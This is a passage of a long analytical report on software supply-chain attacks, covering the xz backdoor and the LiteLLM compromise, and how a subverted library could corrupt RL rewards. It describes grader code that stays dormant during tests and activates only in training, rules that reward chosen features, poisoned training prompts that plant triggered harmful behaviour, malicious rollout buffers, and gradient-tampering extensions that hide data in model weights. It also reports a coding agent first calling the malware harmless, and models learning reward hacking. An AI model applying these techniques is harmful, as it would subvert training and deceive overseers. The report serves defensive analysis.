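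A vendored copy can also differ from the code that people think they have copied. On 5 April 2024, a week after the disclosure, the maintainer of the Rust package liblzma-sys published version 0.3.2. Veracode's *Rust Crate Shipping xz Backdoor* reports that the security company Phylum found the backdoor's test files in it. According to The Hacker News (2024), the files were in the package that developers downloaded from the Rust registry, but not in GitHub's archives of the same version. Anyone who reviewed only the GitHub archive would have missed them. The package had about 21,000 downloads across all its versions. Collin considers the test files harmless without the trigger.

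### Comparing the tarball with the repository

A comparison of the 5.6.0 tarball with the repository would have listed the altered support file, which was not in the repository, along with many harmless files. Kekäläinen found that xz's tarballs add version information and a lot of ready-made compiler configuration.

Somebody proposed automatically comparing tarballs with repositories for NixOS, but Malka doubts that this would work, because the two often differ for good reasons. He cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl and regards the difference as a feature.

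A narrower comparison would probably have worked better. The altered file was based on a standard file from a shared collection, so a packager could have compared it with the original. The altered copy had a serial number of 30 instead of 3 and fewer than 30 added lines. Projects normally copy this file unaltered, and a short list of changes to it is much easier to judge than a folder of unfamiliar configuration files.

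Packagers can avoid the comparison by building from the repository. Arch Linux switched its 5.6.1 package to the Git repository on 28 March 2024, and the operating system Haiku moved to GitHub's archives two days later. This removes one hiding place, but a maintainer with commit rights could try to put a trigger in the repository. It would be easier to see there, though it might still go unnoticed. LWN argued that an attacker without this route would have chosen another.

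A second weakness in Debian is that packagers' own repositories may not match the packages they upload. Only 93% of Debian's source packages are tracked on its Git server, and Kekäläinen says some packagers use no version control, including those of Coreutils and Bash, which almost every Linux system contains. Even for tracked packages, nothing forces the repository to match the upload. In a 2025 version of xz, he found that one timestamp differed by a few minutes because the packager had made an honest mistake. Small differences like this make it harder to treat every mismatch as a warning sign.

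He also suggests giving a language model a list of the differences between two releases and asking it to find suspicious changes. A model would not tire of reading generated code. But current models were very probably trained on text about xz, so flagging 5.6.0 today would not show that a model could have done so in February 2024.

Open Source Security (2025), a podcast that interviewed Kekäläinen, described the backdoor as nearly impossible to detect. That seems fair for a packager using the ordinary checks of early 2024. Malka found a mechanical check that detected it, although his first attempt failed.

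### Reproducible builds

Reproducible builds reveal when a build machine has altered its output, because an independent machine building from the same source will produce a different result. If the source itself is malicious, the check finds nothing, because every machine builds from the same malicious code and the results match.

Malka therefore built liblzma twice, once from the maintainer's tarball and once from GitHub's archive of the repository, and compared the results. A clean version gave two identical libraries, as he expected. The backdoored 5.6.1 did too, because the trigger did nothing in a NixOS build. When he set a variable that Red Hat's packaging tools normally set, the libraries differed. The tarball version was 258 kilobytes and the repository version 210, and the tarball version contained a function name that earlier analyses had linked to the backdoor.

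Malka concedes in a footnote that he would have found nothing without this change. His method detects only tarball changes that affect the final product. A distribution would have to apply it to its own packages, using its own build process. If Debian or Fedora had done this in February 2024, they would probably have seen the difference in the first build.

The method also needs packages that build reproducibly. Malka rebuilt the basic tools from 17 versions of NixOS's package collection, dating from 2017 to 2023. xz was reproducible in all of them, but in 12 of the 17 one or two other packages were not. These were usually the same packages, such as the compiler GCC until 2021, so a distribution could apply the check selectively. In theory, the infected xz could also tamper with the second build, since it exists before that build begins, but Malka considers such an attack too complex to be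 likely.

PostgreSQL, the database project that Freund works on, makes the tarball itself reproducible, so anyone can regenerate it from the repository and compare hashes. The same practice at xz would have exposed Jia Tan's extra lines without any need to imitate Red Hat's tools. But each project's maintainers have to adopt it, and a hostile maintainer could decline.

### Code review and waiting

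A reviewer who read every change to xz's repository would have seen new binary files in a folder meant for such files, but no code that extracted the payload. To catch the backdoor, the reviewer would have needed to ask how the files were made and insist on being able to remake them.

One of the malicious changes, a stray full stop that disabled the Landlock protection, was readable. The commit lists Collin as the committer. Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the full stop, though Jia Tan could also have forged the entry. Some approvals depended on who submitted the change. When Jia Tan sent a change to the settings of OSS-Fuzz, a bot labelled it ready to merge because the account was a listed contact for xz with a record of contributions, and the change went through quickly.

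Przymus and Durieux see no easy way to judge contributors rather than code. Jia Tan gained expertise quickly and put in a lot of time, which looks odd in retrospect, but keen and skilled volunteers do the same. Maintainers who treat such people with suspicion risk losing the help they need. Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that nobody can build a reputation from automated spelling fixes and translations.

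To delay new releases, a team only has to choose a number of days, without judging people or code. Under a 14-day rule, systems could have installed 5.6.0 from 9 March and 5.6.1 from 23 March, both before the disclosure on 29 March. A 30-day rule would have admitted 5.6.0 on 25 March, but it would still have helped, because only systems updated in the last few days before disclosure would have received the backdoor. Debian took 5.6.0 into unstable after two days and into testing after ten. Package managers later adopted cooldowns of a few days, which suit malicious releases that people discover within hours.

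Waiting to install a release also works only if someone else installs it in the meantime. Freund was using Debian unstable, which was among the first to receive xz 5.6.0. If every distribution had waited 35 days, the backdoor would probably have been disclosed later than 34 days after the release.

### Infected images on Docker Hub

The backdoored packages disappeared from the distributions within days, but copies remained elsewhere. In April 2024 a user wrote to a Debian mailing list that the weekly installation discs for the testing branch still contained xz 5.6.0, and asked whether Debian should remove them (Debian, *ISO images with malicious code*, 2024). The malicious tarball is gone from GitHub and the project's website, but Malka could still fetch it from NixOS's store of source files. That copy made his experiment possible, and it means an old NixOS recipe can still build 5.6.0 without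 an error.

The backdoor lasted longest in container images. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (12 August 2025) reports that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub, the main public registry for container images, still contained it about 16 months after its discovery. Binarly, a security company that sells scanning software, found them while testing its tools on nearly 15 terabytes of images. Ten had tags ending in the date 11 March 2024, such as `testing-20240311`, and two had no tag.

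Binarly then listed 24 images that other people had built on top of these, bringing the total to more than 35. It's FOSS's *Security Researchers Find XZ Utils Backdoored Debian Images on Docker Hub* (2025) gives 35 additional images, but Binarly's total includes the original 12. Four of the 24 were the latest version under their name, so a user who asked for the latest image would have received the backdoor. At least two were meant for build machines, including one that runs jobs for GitHub's automation service.

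The true number of infected images is probably higher. Docker Hub holds nearly 12 million repositories and offers no way to look up which images use a given base. Binarly compiled a list of likely repositories by hand and did not look for images built on the 24. It examined only Debian's images because Debian keeps its old ones on Docker Hub, so the number of infected Fedora and openSUSE images is unknown.

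Haruyama (2025), in *Docker Hub Debian image contains CVE-2024-3094 backdoor*, had asked Debian on 6 August to remove the ten tagged images. A member of Debian's cloud team replied the same day that the team did not maintain the images, referred Binarly to the people who did, and closed the report. Those maintainers decided to leave the images in place. Tianon Gravi, replying for them, called the possible routes of attack "wafer thin" and said the images were very old and came from development branches that nobody should use in production.

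Binarly agreed that an attacker would need the private key, network access to the container and an SSH server running inside it, which few containers have. But it still saw a significant risk in public images with a backdoor that someone might reach over a network. Gravi's argument is persuasive for this backdoor, because it works only under such narrow conditions, but would be much weaker for malicious code that ran in every container. Naming one of these images by digest in a Dockerfile would not help in either case, because the build will fetch the infected copy for as long as Docker Hub keeps it, whereas deleting the image would at least make the build fail.

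Builders can search their stored images for the backdoor, but a simple search for version 5.6.1 would also flag Debian's repaired package, whose version number also begins with 5.6.1. Binarly's free scanner instead looks for the unusual function resolvers that the backdoor needed. The company had the scanner ready within a day of the disclosure and claims it gives almost no false alarms, but it knew to look for this technique only because Freund had found an example.

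### Code that stays dormant during tests

The xz backdoor targeted SSH servers and did not alter rewards. A sandbox containing the infected library would still have scored the date-parser task correctly. According to Debian's *CVE-2024-3094*, the official description of the flaw, any program linked to the library could have its data intercepted and modified. Such a library can do this to a program that loads it, but the code that researchers analysed looked for the SSH server.

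The same kind of attack could work through a library that a grader loads. Before training starts, the builders run the grader on the original code, which should score 0, and on the known repair, which should score 1. If they do this from a command line on a build server, the malicious code may stay dormant, as the xz backdoor did when someone started sshd by hand. It can then become active when the training program launches the grader with other settings and no terminal, so the grader passes every test and malfunctions only in training.

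In Malka's experiment, the two libraries were identical in his own build system, and a single variable made the difference between a clean result and an infected one. Builders who test a grader should therefore start it the way training does, from the same image and with the same launching program, user, settings and network access. Malicious code could use any remaining difference to tell the test from the real run. Freund found the delay because he measured logins on a machine that was running normally. The equivalent for a grader would be to record its running time and behaviour during actual rollouts.

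### Luck and openness

Schneier concluded on his blog, Schneier on Security, a few days after the disclosure that "we got really, really lucky". Kekäläinen also calls the discovery lucky, as do Przymus and Durieux. Schneier also said he believed that similar operations had succeeded before, in open or closed software. This is plausible, but the xz case cannot confirm it, because one failed attempt is not enough to estimate how many attempts there were.

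Red Hat was more hopeful in its account of the response, saying the event showed the strength of the open-source community. According to Red Hat, Freund wrote to Debian's security team on 27 March, a day earlier than in Cox's timeline. Red Hat then brought in CISA, the United States government's cybersecurity agency, and 48 organisations joined the coordinated work before the public announcement on 29 March. The stable versions of Fedora and of Red Hat's own Linux were unaffected, but Red Hat reinstalled every company machine that ran an affected Fedora version.

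Openness helps explain how fast events moved after Freund became suspicious, but not why he became suspicious. Red Hat looked up the malicious code's hash on VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and the verdicts of many antivirus programs, and found no record of it. Valgrind, however, had automatically reported errors, which were among the oddities that led Freund to the backdoor.

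There had already been other chances to find the backdoor because the project was open. Gentoo users saw crashes on the day 5.6.0 came out, though an ordinary bug in the new function-selection code caused them, and the Valgrind errors followed in early March. Jia Tan answered both in public. An attacker who is also the maintainer can use the same open channels to reassure people.

The backdoor stayed out of stable distributions mainly because they adopt new versions slowly and pass them through testing branches first. This gave Freund some time, but not much. The infected library had reached the staging area for Ubuntu's next release, due in April, though not yet the development version. The change to systemd would have come too late for any release that had already settled on an older version. Luck therefore probably mattered most in the timing. If the backdoor had searched memory slightly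 faster, the delay might have been a few hundredths of a second instead of half a second, and Freund might not have noticed it before the April releases.

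## How a subverted library can corrupt rewards and the trained model

The xz backdoor replaced one function in a login server and left the compression code working normally. Someone who wanted to influence an AI model would instead target the code that turns the model's answers into rewards. Random errors in the rewards mostly slow learning, but errors in a consistent direction can teach the model a habit the attacker chose. Teaching a habit takes far fewer wrong rewards than slowing learning does, so a grader that is almost always right can still train a model badly.

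### Libraries between an answer and its reward

In the date-parser task, pytest loads the date library and its dependencies along with the tests. It also loads plug-ins from any installed package that declares one, even if no test mentions that package, and a start-up hook would run before all of them. All this code runs in one process, and Python lets code in one package replace functions in another. A malicious dependency of the date library could therefore change how pytest counts failures, even though pytest itself had not been tampered with.

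Malicious code that runs at the end of grading, where the test results become a single reward, can alter every reward, but somebody would probably notice the jump in the pass rate. Code that runs earlier can be selective. For example, if a test compares two values with a numpy function, a malicious version of that function could treat different values as equal only when a certain pattern appears.

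Tasks with written answers also depend on parsing code. A grader for mathematics finds the final answer in the model's text, converts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. Even uncompromised versions of this code make many mistakes, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors. In one audit it cites, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers written in other forms. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of them. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger.

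An attacker could disguise sabotage as a mistake like these, since a reviewer who found an off-by-one rule would most likely report it as a bug. Such mistakes also mean that an ordinary parser update can shift rewards in the middle of a training run.

Rule-based maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) attributes to brittle matching rules. An attacker would more often want wrong answers to pass, so in mathematics a rise in false passes is more suspicious than a rise in false rejections. The same attack would be harder to notice in coding tasks, because weak tests already let wrong programs through.

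After grading, each reward goes into the training program's rollout buffer, which handles every task and runs outside the sandbox.

| Code | Where it runs | What a malicious version could change | Tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runner and its plug-ins | With the grader | Whether a failed test counts as a failure | All tasks that use the same version |
| Library under repair and its dependencies | With the grader | The results that the tests see | Tasks built from that project |
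| Answer parser and comparison code | With the grader | Which answers count as equal | All tasks of that type |
| Rollout buffer | In the training program | The stored reward and the record of what the model saw | All tasks |
| Extension to the machine learning runtime | In the training program | The update to the model, even if every reward is correct | All tasks |

### Random errors

Suppose a malicious or broken grader reverses each verdict with probability *e*, whatever the answer looks like. If an approach to a task produces a correct answer with probability *p*, it earns a reward when the answer is correct and the grader is right, or when the answer is wrong and the grader is wrong too. Its expected reward is

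*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

If one approach succeeds 70% of the time and another succeeds 40% of the time, their expected rewards at *e* = 0.2 are 0.62 and 0.44. The gap between them has narrowed from 0.30 to 0.18, so the model learns more slowly. At *e* = 0.5 both approaches earn 0.5 and the model has nothing to learn from, and above 0.5 the worse approach earns more.

Real graders rarely make both kinds of error equally often. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use *J*, which is 1 minus the false-pass rate minus the false-failure rate. When both rates equal *e*, *J* is the 1 − 2*e* in the formula above. Their mathematical model predicts that noise changes only the speed of learning while *J* is positive, and that training makes the model worse when *J* is negative. They trained a small Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial grading errors, and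 the switch from learning to unlearning came at about *J* = 0, as predicted.

Other experiments gave less consistent results. Gupta and Joshi report that a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, where *J* is still 0.4. In another study, reversing only 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. When the amount of training is fixed, slower learning also lowers final performance, because the run ends before the model catches up.

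Random sabotage could waste a lot of computing time, but it is easy to find. If a grader reverses 10% of its verdicts, someone who checks 1,000 verdicts by hand should find about 100 mistakes.

### A rule that always pays for one feature

Suppose a malicious comparison library grades answers correctly unless they contain a particular feature, such as an unusual function name, in which case it always reports a pass. Answers with the feature earn a reward of 1, while answers without it earn 0.4 on average because the model solves 40% of the tasks. Including the feature therefore earns more than even an honest approach that works 95% of the time.

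A simple model of learning shows how fast the feature can spread. At each training step, the probability *p* of a behaviour changes in proportion to *p* × exp(0.1*r*), where *r* is its average reward, and the probabilities are then rescaled so that they add up to 1. The calculation is easiest in odds:

1. The model produces the feature once in 10,000 rollouts, so the odds start at 1 to 9,999.
2. Each step multiplies the odds by exp(0.1 × (1 − 0.4)) = exp(0.06), an increase of about 6%.
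3. The odds are even when exp(0.06*t*) = 9,999, which gives *t* = ln(9,999)/0.06, or about 153 steps.

The feature appears in 1% of rollouts after about 77 steps and in 99% after about 230. Someone watching only the average reward would see little change for the first 77 steps and then a steady improvement, as in successful training.

An audit at the start would probably miss the rule. Only 1 rollout in 10,000 has the feature, and 40% of those would have passed anyway, so a random sample of 1,000 verdicts has about a 6% chance of containing a wrong one. A known-answer check would also miss it unless one of the test submissions had the feature.

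#### Assumptions behind the 153 steps

The calculation holds the honest reward at 0.4. A model that solved 90% of its tasks would gain only 0.1 from the feature, and the same formula gives about 921 steps. Real training also improves the honest answers while the feature spreads, which reduces the feature's advantage. The feature adds the most reward on tasks that the model usually fails.

The rule must also give its reward consistently. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a rule rewarded a feature only half the time, and the model did not exploit it.

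The formula's largest simplification is that it uses the true average reward of every behaviour at every step, however rare the behaviour. In real training, the model learns only from the rollouts that are sampled. With 256 rollouts per step, a behaviour with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 would appear about once every 39 steps.

GRPO, an algorithm many groups use for this kind of training, makes rare behaviours grow even more slowly. It samples several answers to the same task, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. In the version that Rad and colleagues analyse, a rare behaviour's probability grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of that probability. With the example's numbers and a step size of 0.1, their equation gives about 82,000 steps, compared with 153 from the simple formula.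 For a feature that starts in one rollout out of ten, the equation gives about 110 steps and the simple formula about 37.

Neither formula captures everything. A language model that learns a habit on one task tends to use it on others, so the habit can spread faster than a task-by-task calculation allows. GRPO also gives a lone success a large weight. If one answer out of eight passes, its adjusted score is about 2.6, compared with 1 for each passing answer when half the group passes. A false pass on a hard task therefore changes the model more than a false pass on an easy one. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers gave language model judges eight artificial biases. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A few hundred steps is therefore a realistic scale for features that a model already produces fairly often.

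Training cannot reinforce a feature that the model never produces, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor still gives zero. Rad and colleagues derive the same limit for GRPO, which can strengthen only behaviour that the model already shows. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but a feature that would appear once in a trillion rollouts will not appear in a real run. The attacker therefore has to choose a feature that the model already produces occasionally, or get one into the model's instructions or training data by another route.

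### What language models learned from wrong rewards

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on language models in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could always compute the correct verdict. They added errors to the grader one type at a time and tracked both the reward it gave and the reward a correct grader would have given.

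Moderate random grading errors slowed training but barely changed the models' final accuracy. A rule that rejected correct answers in one common format had the same effect, because the models stopped using that format. Rules that accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. When the grader passed any answer close enough to the true one, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every rollout then earned the same reward, so the training algorithm had almost no differences in reward to learn from, and the models stopped improving well short of normal accuracy.

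Gupta and Joshi also made the grader pass any answer that contained a chosen word. Accuracy was 85.6% under an honest grader, but it stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of its usual working, which remained mostly correct. With "python", it instead wrote program code that nobody ran, followed by a made-up output. It answered −33.054 for the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637.

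The attacker's choice of feature therefore matters as much as the size of the reward, because rewarding a word reinforces the habits the model learned alongside it in earlier training. This also makes the damage hard to predict from the grader's error rate. Egashira and colleagues report that a rule tolerating errors on only one side of the true answer could cause a collapse, while a rule tolerating errors on both sides caused only a plateau, even though it made more mistakes. Most reviewers would see a slightly lopsided tolerance in a comparison function as a trivial flaw.

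Rejecting correct answers can also steer a model. Gupta and Joshi note that when the grader rejected correct answers written in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. An attacker could use the same method to steer a model away from a safe way of writing code, although none of these experiments tested that.

The arithmetic task is narrow and both models are small. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden behaviour during broader training by changing only the training data. They added 200 prepared prompts, about 2% of the data on average, to ordinary training in mathematics, science and coding. On the added prompts, the model could earn its reward only by answering a harmful request as well as the ordinary question. The grader's code was intact and rewarded correct answers as designed.

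The researchers trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models gave harmful answers to between 9% and 25% of test requests containing the attackers' trigger. After training, they did so for between 60% and 76%. Without the trigger, the models behaved about as safely as models trained on clean data and scored similarly on ordinary tasks, so a routine evaluation would not have revealed the change.

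This was data poisoning without a compromised package. But a compromised library that loads the training tasks could add such prompts, and the result suggests a few hundred altered examples can be enough. The number of altered examples may matter more than their percentage, because Guo and colleagues found that 200 prompts were enough regardless of dataset size.

Replacing the bad library does not undo what the model has learned. Gupta and Joshi describe an attempt to rescue models from a rule like the "python" one by switching regularly to a perfect grader. Using it at every second step prevented a collapse, but the models kept producing the rewarded feature. In another study, researchers trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and the quality of their real work collapsed.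 A team that trains new models on the output of older ones could therefore pass on a corrupted habit even after removing every malicious package.

### A malicious rollout buffer

Vyas and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a real package compromise, an attack they call TrojanentRL. The attacker cannot see or edit the victim's training script, and only publishes an altered version of a component that the victim downloads and uses unchanged. The project is therefore infected as soon as the victim adds the component, before training begins.

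The altered rollout buffer behaves normally for nearly all the data it stores. It contains a small detector for a trigger, a patch of white pixels in the corner of the game's image. When the patch is present, the buffer changes the stored data so that one action chosen by the attacker appears to earn a higher reward. The learning algorithm then trains the agent to take that action whenever it sees the patch. The network's design and the training algorithm stay the same, so a reviewer who compared them with the published versions would find no differences.

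Each agent trained for 80 million time steps, and the attack altered 0.020% to 0.025% of the training samples, or 16,000 to 20,000. Vyas and colleagues then compared the agents with clean ones over 150 episodes of each game.

| Game | Normal score kept without the trigger | Score lost when the trigger appeared | Attacker's action taken when the trigger appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
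| Breakout | 97.8% | 40.8% | 29.9% |
| Qbert | 89.5% | 70.9% | 31.3% |
| Space Invaders | 98.0% | 77.9% | 23.5% |
| Seaquest | 75.8% | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Beam Rider | 91.3% | 92.2% | 100.0% |

The attack worked almost perfectly in three games and only partly in the other three. In Space Invaders, the agent took the attacker's intended action less than a quarter of the time but still lost most of its score, so the attacker could disrupt it much more reliably than control it. The attack was also easier to detect in some games than in others. The Seaquest agent lost about a quarter of its normal score, which a developer with a clean agent for comparison would notice.

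Vyas and colleagues describe the attack as rivalling earlier ones that need access to the victim's training code. The results support this for some games, but BadRL, one of those earlier attacks, produced the attacker's action 89.9% of the time in Breakout and 99.8% in Space Invaders, far more often than the altered buffer did. The altered buffer's advantage is that it requires less access.

#### Defences tested and not tested

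Vyas and colleagues also tested two published methods for removing hidden behaviour from trained agents, SHINE and BIRD. They ran these defences only against an older attack called TrojDRL and their own second attack, InfrectroRL, which edits the weights of a finished model and involves no altered buffer. Both methods repaired the TrojDRL agents in all three games tested but failed against InfrectroRL. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the repaired TrojDRL agents scored about 20 and the InfrectroRL agents about −20.

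Nobody ran either defence against TrojanentRL. Its resistance to retraining has been argued but not tested, and it lasts only while the altered buffer stays installed. A defender who installed a clean buffer and trained a new agent from scratch would probably be rid of the hidden behaviour, but it would be hard to know that the buffer was the cause.

#### From Atari agents to language models

The Atari agents start with no skills, choose from a handful of actions and receive rewards throughout the game. A language model starts with strong habits, chooses among many thousands of word fragments at each step, and in coding tasks usually receives one reward at the end of a rollout. Any untrained Pong agent constantly tries the attacker's chosen action, but a language model might never do the equivalent during training, such as writing a particular security flaw into a program, and then a false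 reward could not reinforce it.

The percentages do not carry over to language models either. A language model run with 256 rollouts per step would produce 256,000 rollouts in 1,000 steps, and 0.02% of those is about 51. It is unknown whether 51 altered rollouts could plant a reliable behaviour. *Backdoors in RLVR* used 200 prepared prompts, which suggests that only a few times more may be needed. However, its training went over the data five times and sampled eight answers per prompt, so each prepared prompt had many chances to influence the model.

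The trust placed in the buffer does carry over to language models. Their training programs also store attempts and rewards together and later read them back without checking the rewards again. A change to this data could be easier to spot, since people can read the stored text, while nobody looks through millions of game images. But if only the reward changes, a reader would have to regrade the attempt to notice.

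Checking rewards would not catch every attack of this type. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) presents Daze, an attack in which a compromised simulator plants a hidden behaviour in the robot trained in it, without altering or even observing the rewards. The nearest equivalent for a coding model is the sandbox, which produces the output the model sees after each command. A package installed there could change that output even if the grader ran on a separate machine with clean software. This is an analogy, since the published demonstration used a wheeled robot, not a language model.

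### Extensions to machine learning runtimes

An attacker who controls code deep inside the training program can alter what the model learns from its rewards without changing the rewards themselves. Neural networks run on software called a runtime, which schedules the calculations on the hardware. Most runtimes accept extensions from other companies, because no single project can support every kind of chip. For speed, these extensions work directly on the model's data in memory.

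In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, originally developed at Microsoft. The extension can read and change the gradients, the numbers used to update each weight, after the training program calculates them but before it applies them.

They tested it on image classifiers. An accomplice adds one picture to the training data, prepared with an invisible mark that the extension recognises. The extension then repeats and amplifies that picture's influence, and the finished model misclassifies images that carry the attacker's trigger. The attack succeeded between 92.0% and 97.7% of the time on three standard image collections, compared with at most 3.2% when the prepared picture was used without the extension. In the version that ran inside ONNX Runtime, the models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images.

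Five malware scanners, including ClamAV and YARA, did not flag the extension. They look for actions such as opening a network connection or starting a new program, but this extension only multiplies and compares numbers, as a legitimate one does. Rahaman and colleagues note that signatures and reproducible builds would not have helped either, since they do not cover what a package does to the numbers in memory.

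The experiment did not involve reinforcement learning, so its results do not directly show how well the method would work on a model trained with rewards. The exposure also differs between runtimes. ONNX Runtime gives a training extension unusually broad access to gradients. In PyTorch, malicious code would have to use the documented points where programs can attach their own functions to the calculation. Any package the training program imports can use those points, so PyTorch's narrower design makes the attack less convenient but does not prevent it.

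Rahaman and colleagues also used the extension to steal a training run's settings, such as its learning rate. It hid them in the finished language model by making tiny changes to groups of 1,024 weights. Anyone who had the secret code and could download the model could recover the settings. Recovery was perfect in all 57 runs, although the hidden message was only 14 bits long. The attacker does not need a network connection from the training machines to get this kind of information, because the victim publishes it with the model.

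Researchers demonstrated both TrojanentRL and the runtime extension in experiments they fully controlled. Vyas and colleagues cite torchtriton and xz as evidence that attackers can get code into such places, and Rahaman and colleagues cite xz and the compromise of LiteLLM, a package that lets programs call many companies' models through one interface. Neither torchtriton nor xz involved altered rewards. A real case of reward tampering could also be hard to distinguish from weak tests, and Gupta and Joshi found no studies of training with faulty grading on long, multi-step tasks, the kind coding agents now train on.

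## Compromised releases of AI packages, 2024–2026

The person or group using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the ability to publish xz releases. An attacker can gain the same ability much faster by stealing a publishing token, a string of characters that a registry accepts in place of a password. Since late 2024, attackers have used stolen tokens to publish malicious versions of popular AI packages. Their code is cruder than the xz backdoor, and defenders have usually found it within hours.

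An early case was Ultralytics, a Python package for recognising objects in images. In December 2024, attackers got into the project's automated release process on GitHub and published versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. PyPI published an analysis of the attack the following week.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains how one such theft leads to another. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, many with look-alike names, and people create 700 to 800 new projects there a day. In the newer attacks, thieves instead insert malware into a widely used package, and the malware collects credentials from every machine that installs it. If these include PyPI or GitHub tokens, the thieves can use them to publish malicious versions of more packages.

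### From the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM

The best-documented case is LiteLLM, a library that provides a single interface to many companies' models. According to PyPI, it is installed 15 to 20 million times a week. It can enter a training environment as a dependency of an agent program or of a grader that uses a language model to judge answers.

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, Aqua Security's free tool for finding known vulnerabilities in software. After disclosing an earlier breach on 1 March 2026, Aqua replaced its credentials over several days instead of revoking them all at once. The company says in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) that the attacker could have used a token that still worked to copy the new credentials.

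On 19 March, the criminal group TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action, a ready-made step that projects add to their automated builds. Projects that had pinned the action by tag would have run the new code without changing their own files. Pinning to a commit hash would have kept the old code, which is why PyPI recommends it.

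LiteLLM ran Trivy as a security check in its own release process. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) give three reasons this check led to a leak.

- Every step of the process ran in one shared environment.
- That environment held long-lived passwords and tokens for publishing to PyPI and to container registries.
- LiteLLM had not pinned the version of Trivy, so the scan fetched the malicious one.

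The scanner could therefore read the publishing credentials, which it did not need. Five days after the attack on Trivy, TeamPCP uploaded its own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

It is not certain that the attack began with Trivy. LiteLLM "believes" it did, while PyPI states it as fact. A follow-up article by the AI company FutureSearch instead blames a scanner from the security firm Checkmarx, which TeamPCP had also compromised. The malware sent some of its data to a domain that imitated Checkmarx's name, which may explain the confusion. LiteLLM's account is more detailed and concerns the company's own systems.

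### Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* describes them as two different attacks. The malicious code in 1.82.7 was in LiteLLM's server component and started only when a program imported that component. Version 1.82.8 contained the same code plus a hook that runs whenever Python starts.

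Neither compromised LiteLLM version had a matching release on GitHub. The public source code was clean, so a reviewer who read only the repository would have found nothing, as with the trigger of the xz backdoor. But comparing the published package with its source is easier for LiteLLM, which was mostly readable Python, than for xz, whose tarballs contained many generated files. After the attack, LiteLLM compared its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with their source, and each one matched its commit.

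According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, and credentials for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. FutureSearch adds shell histories, cryptocurrency wallets and the files where developers keep a project's secrets. The malware encrypted the data it collected and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's.

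It also tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines. If it found a Kubernetes access token, it read all the secrets stored in the cluster and tried to start a container with full access on every machine. If an organisation ran its sandboxes on such a cluster and the infected container's token had enough rights, the attack could have compromised far more than one sandbox.

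#### The crash that exposed the malware

Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, found the malware because it crashed his laptop. The start-up hook launched a second Python process to steal data. That process also ran the hook and launched a third, and so on until about 11,000 processes had brought the machine to a halt. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) contains the log of McMahon's investigation, which he carried out with the coding agent Claude Code.

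The agent at first attributed the processes to a harmless fault in its own tools and stated that the encoded commands were not malware. McMahon kept asking, and at 11:40 the agent found the hook in the LiteLLM package. At 11:58 McMahon downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI inside an isolated container, confirmed that it contained the hook, and wrote to PyPI's security team.

McMahon had pinned LiteLLM to an older version in his own project, which was unaffected. The malware came through a plug-in in his code editor. The editor started the plug-in with `uvx`, which fetched the plug-in's dependencies afresh, including LiteLLM. Harbor's sample test script also uses `uvx` to run pytest. Pinning a project's dependencies therefore does not protect against tools started separately with such a command.

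According to InfoQ (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy noted that the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without this mistake. Programming errors also exposed the xz backdoor by making its code slow.

TeamPCP also tried to slow the response. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that hundreds of automated accounts flooded the public GitHub discussion of the attack, and that someone using the owner's account closed the discussion. In its follow-up, FutureSearch cites an analysis that found 76% of these accounts had also posted in an earlier flood about Trivy.

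### How long the files were available

Published figures for the March attack range from 40 minutes to three hours.

| Source | Time available | End of availability (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not stated exactly |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 11:25 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 13:11 (calculated from the upload of 1.82.7) |
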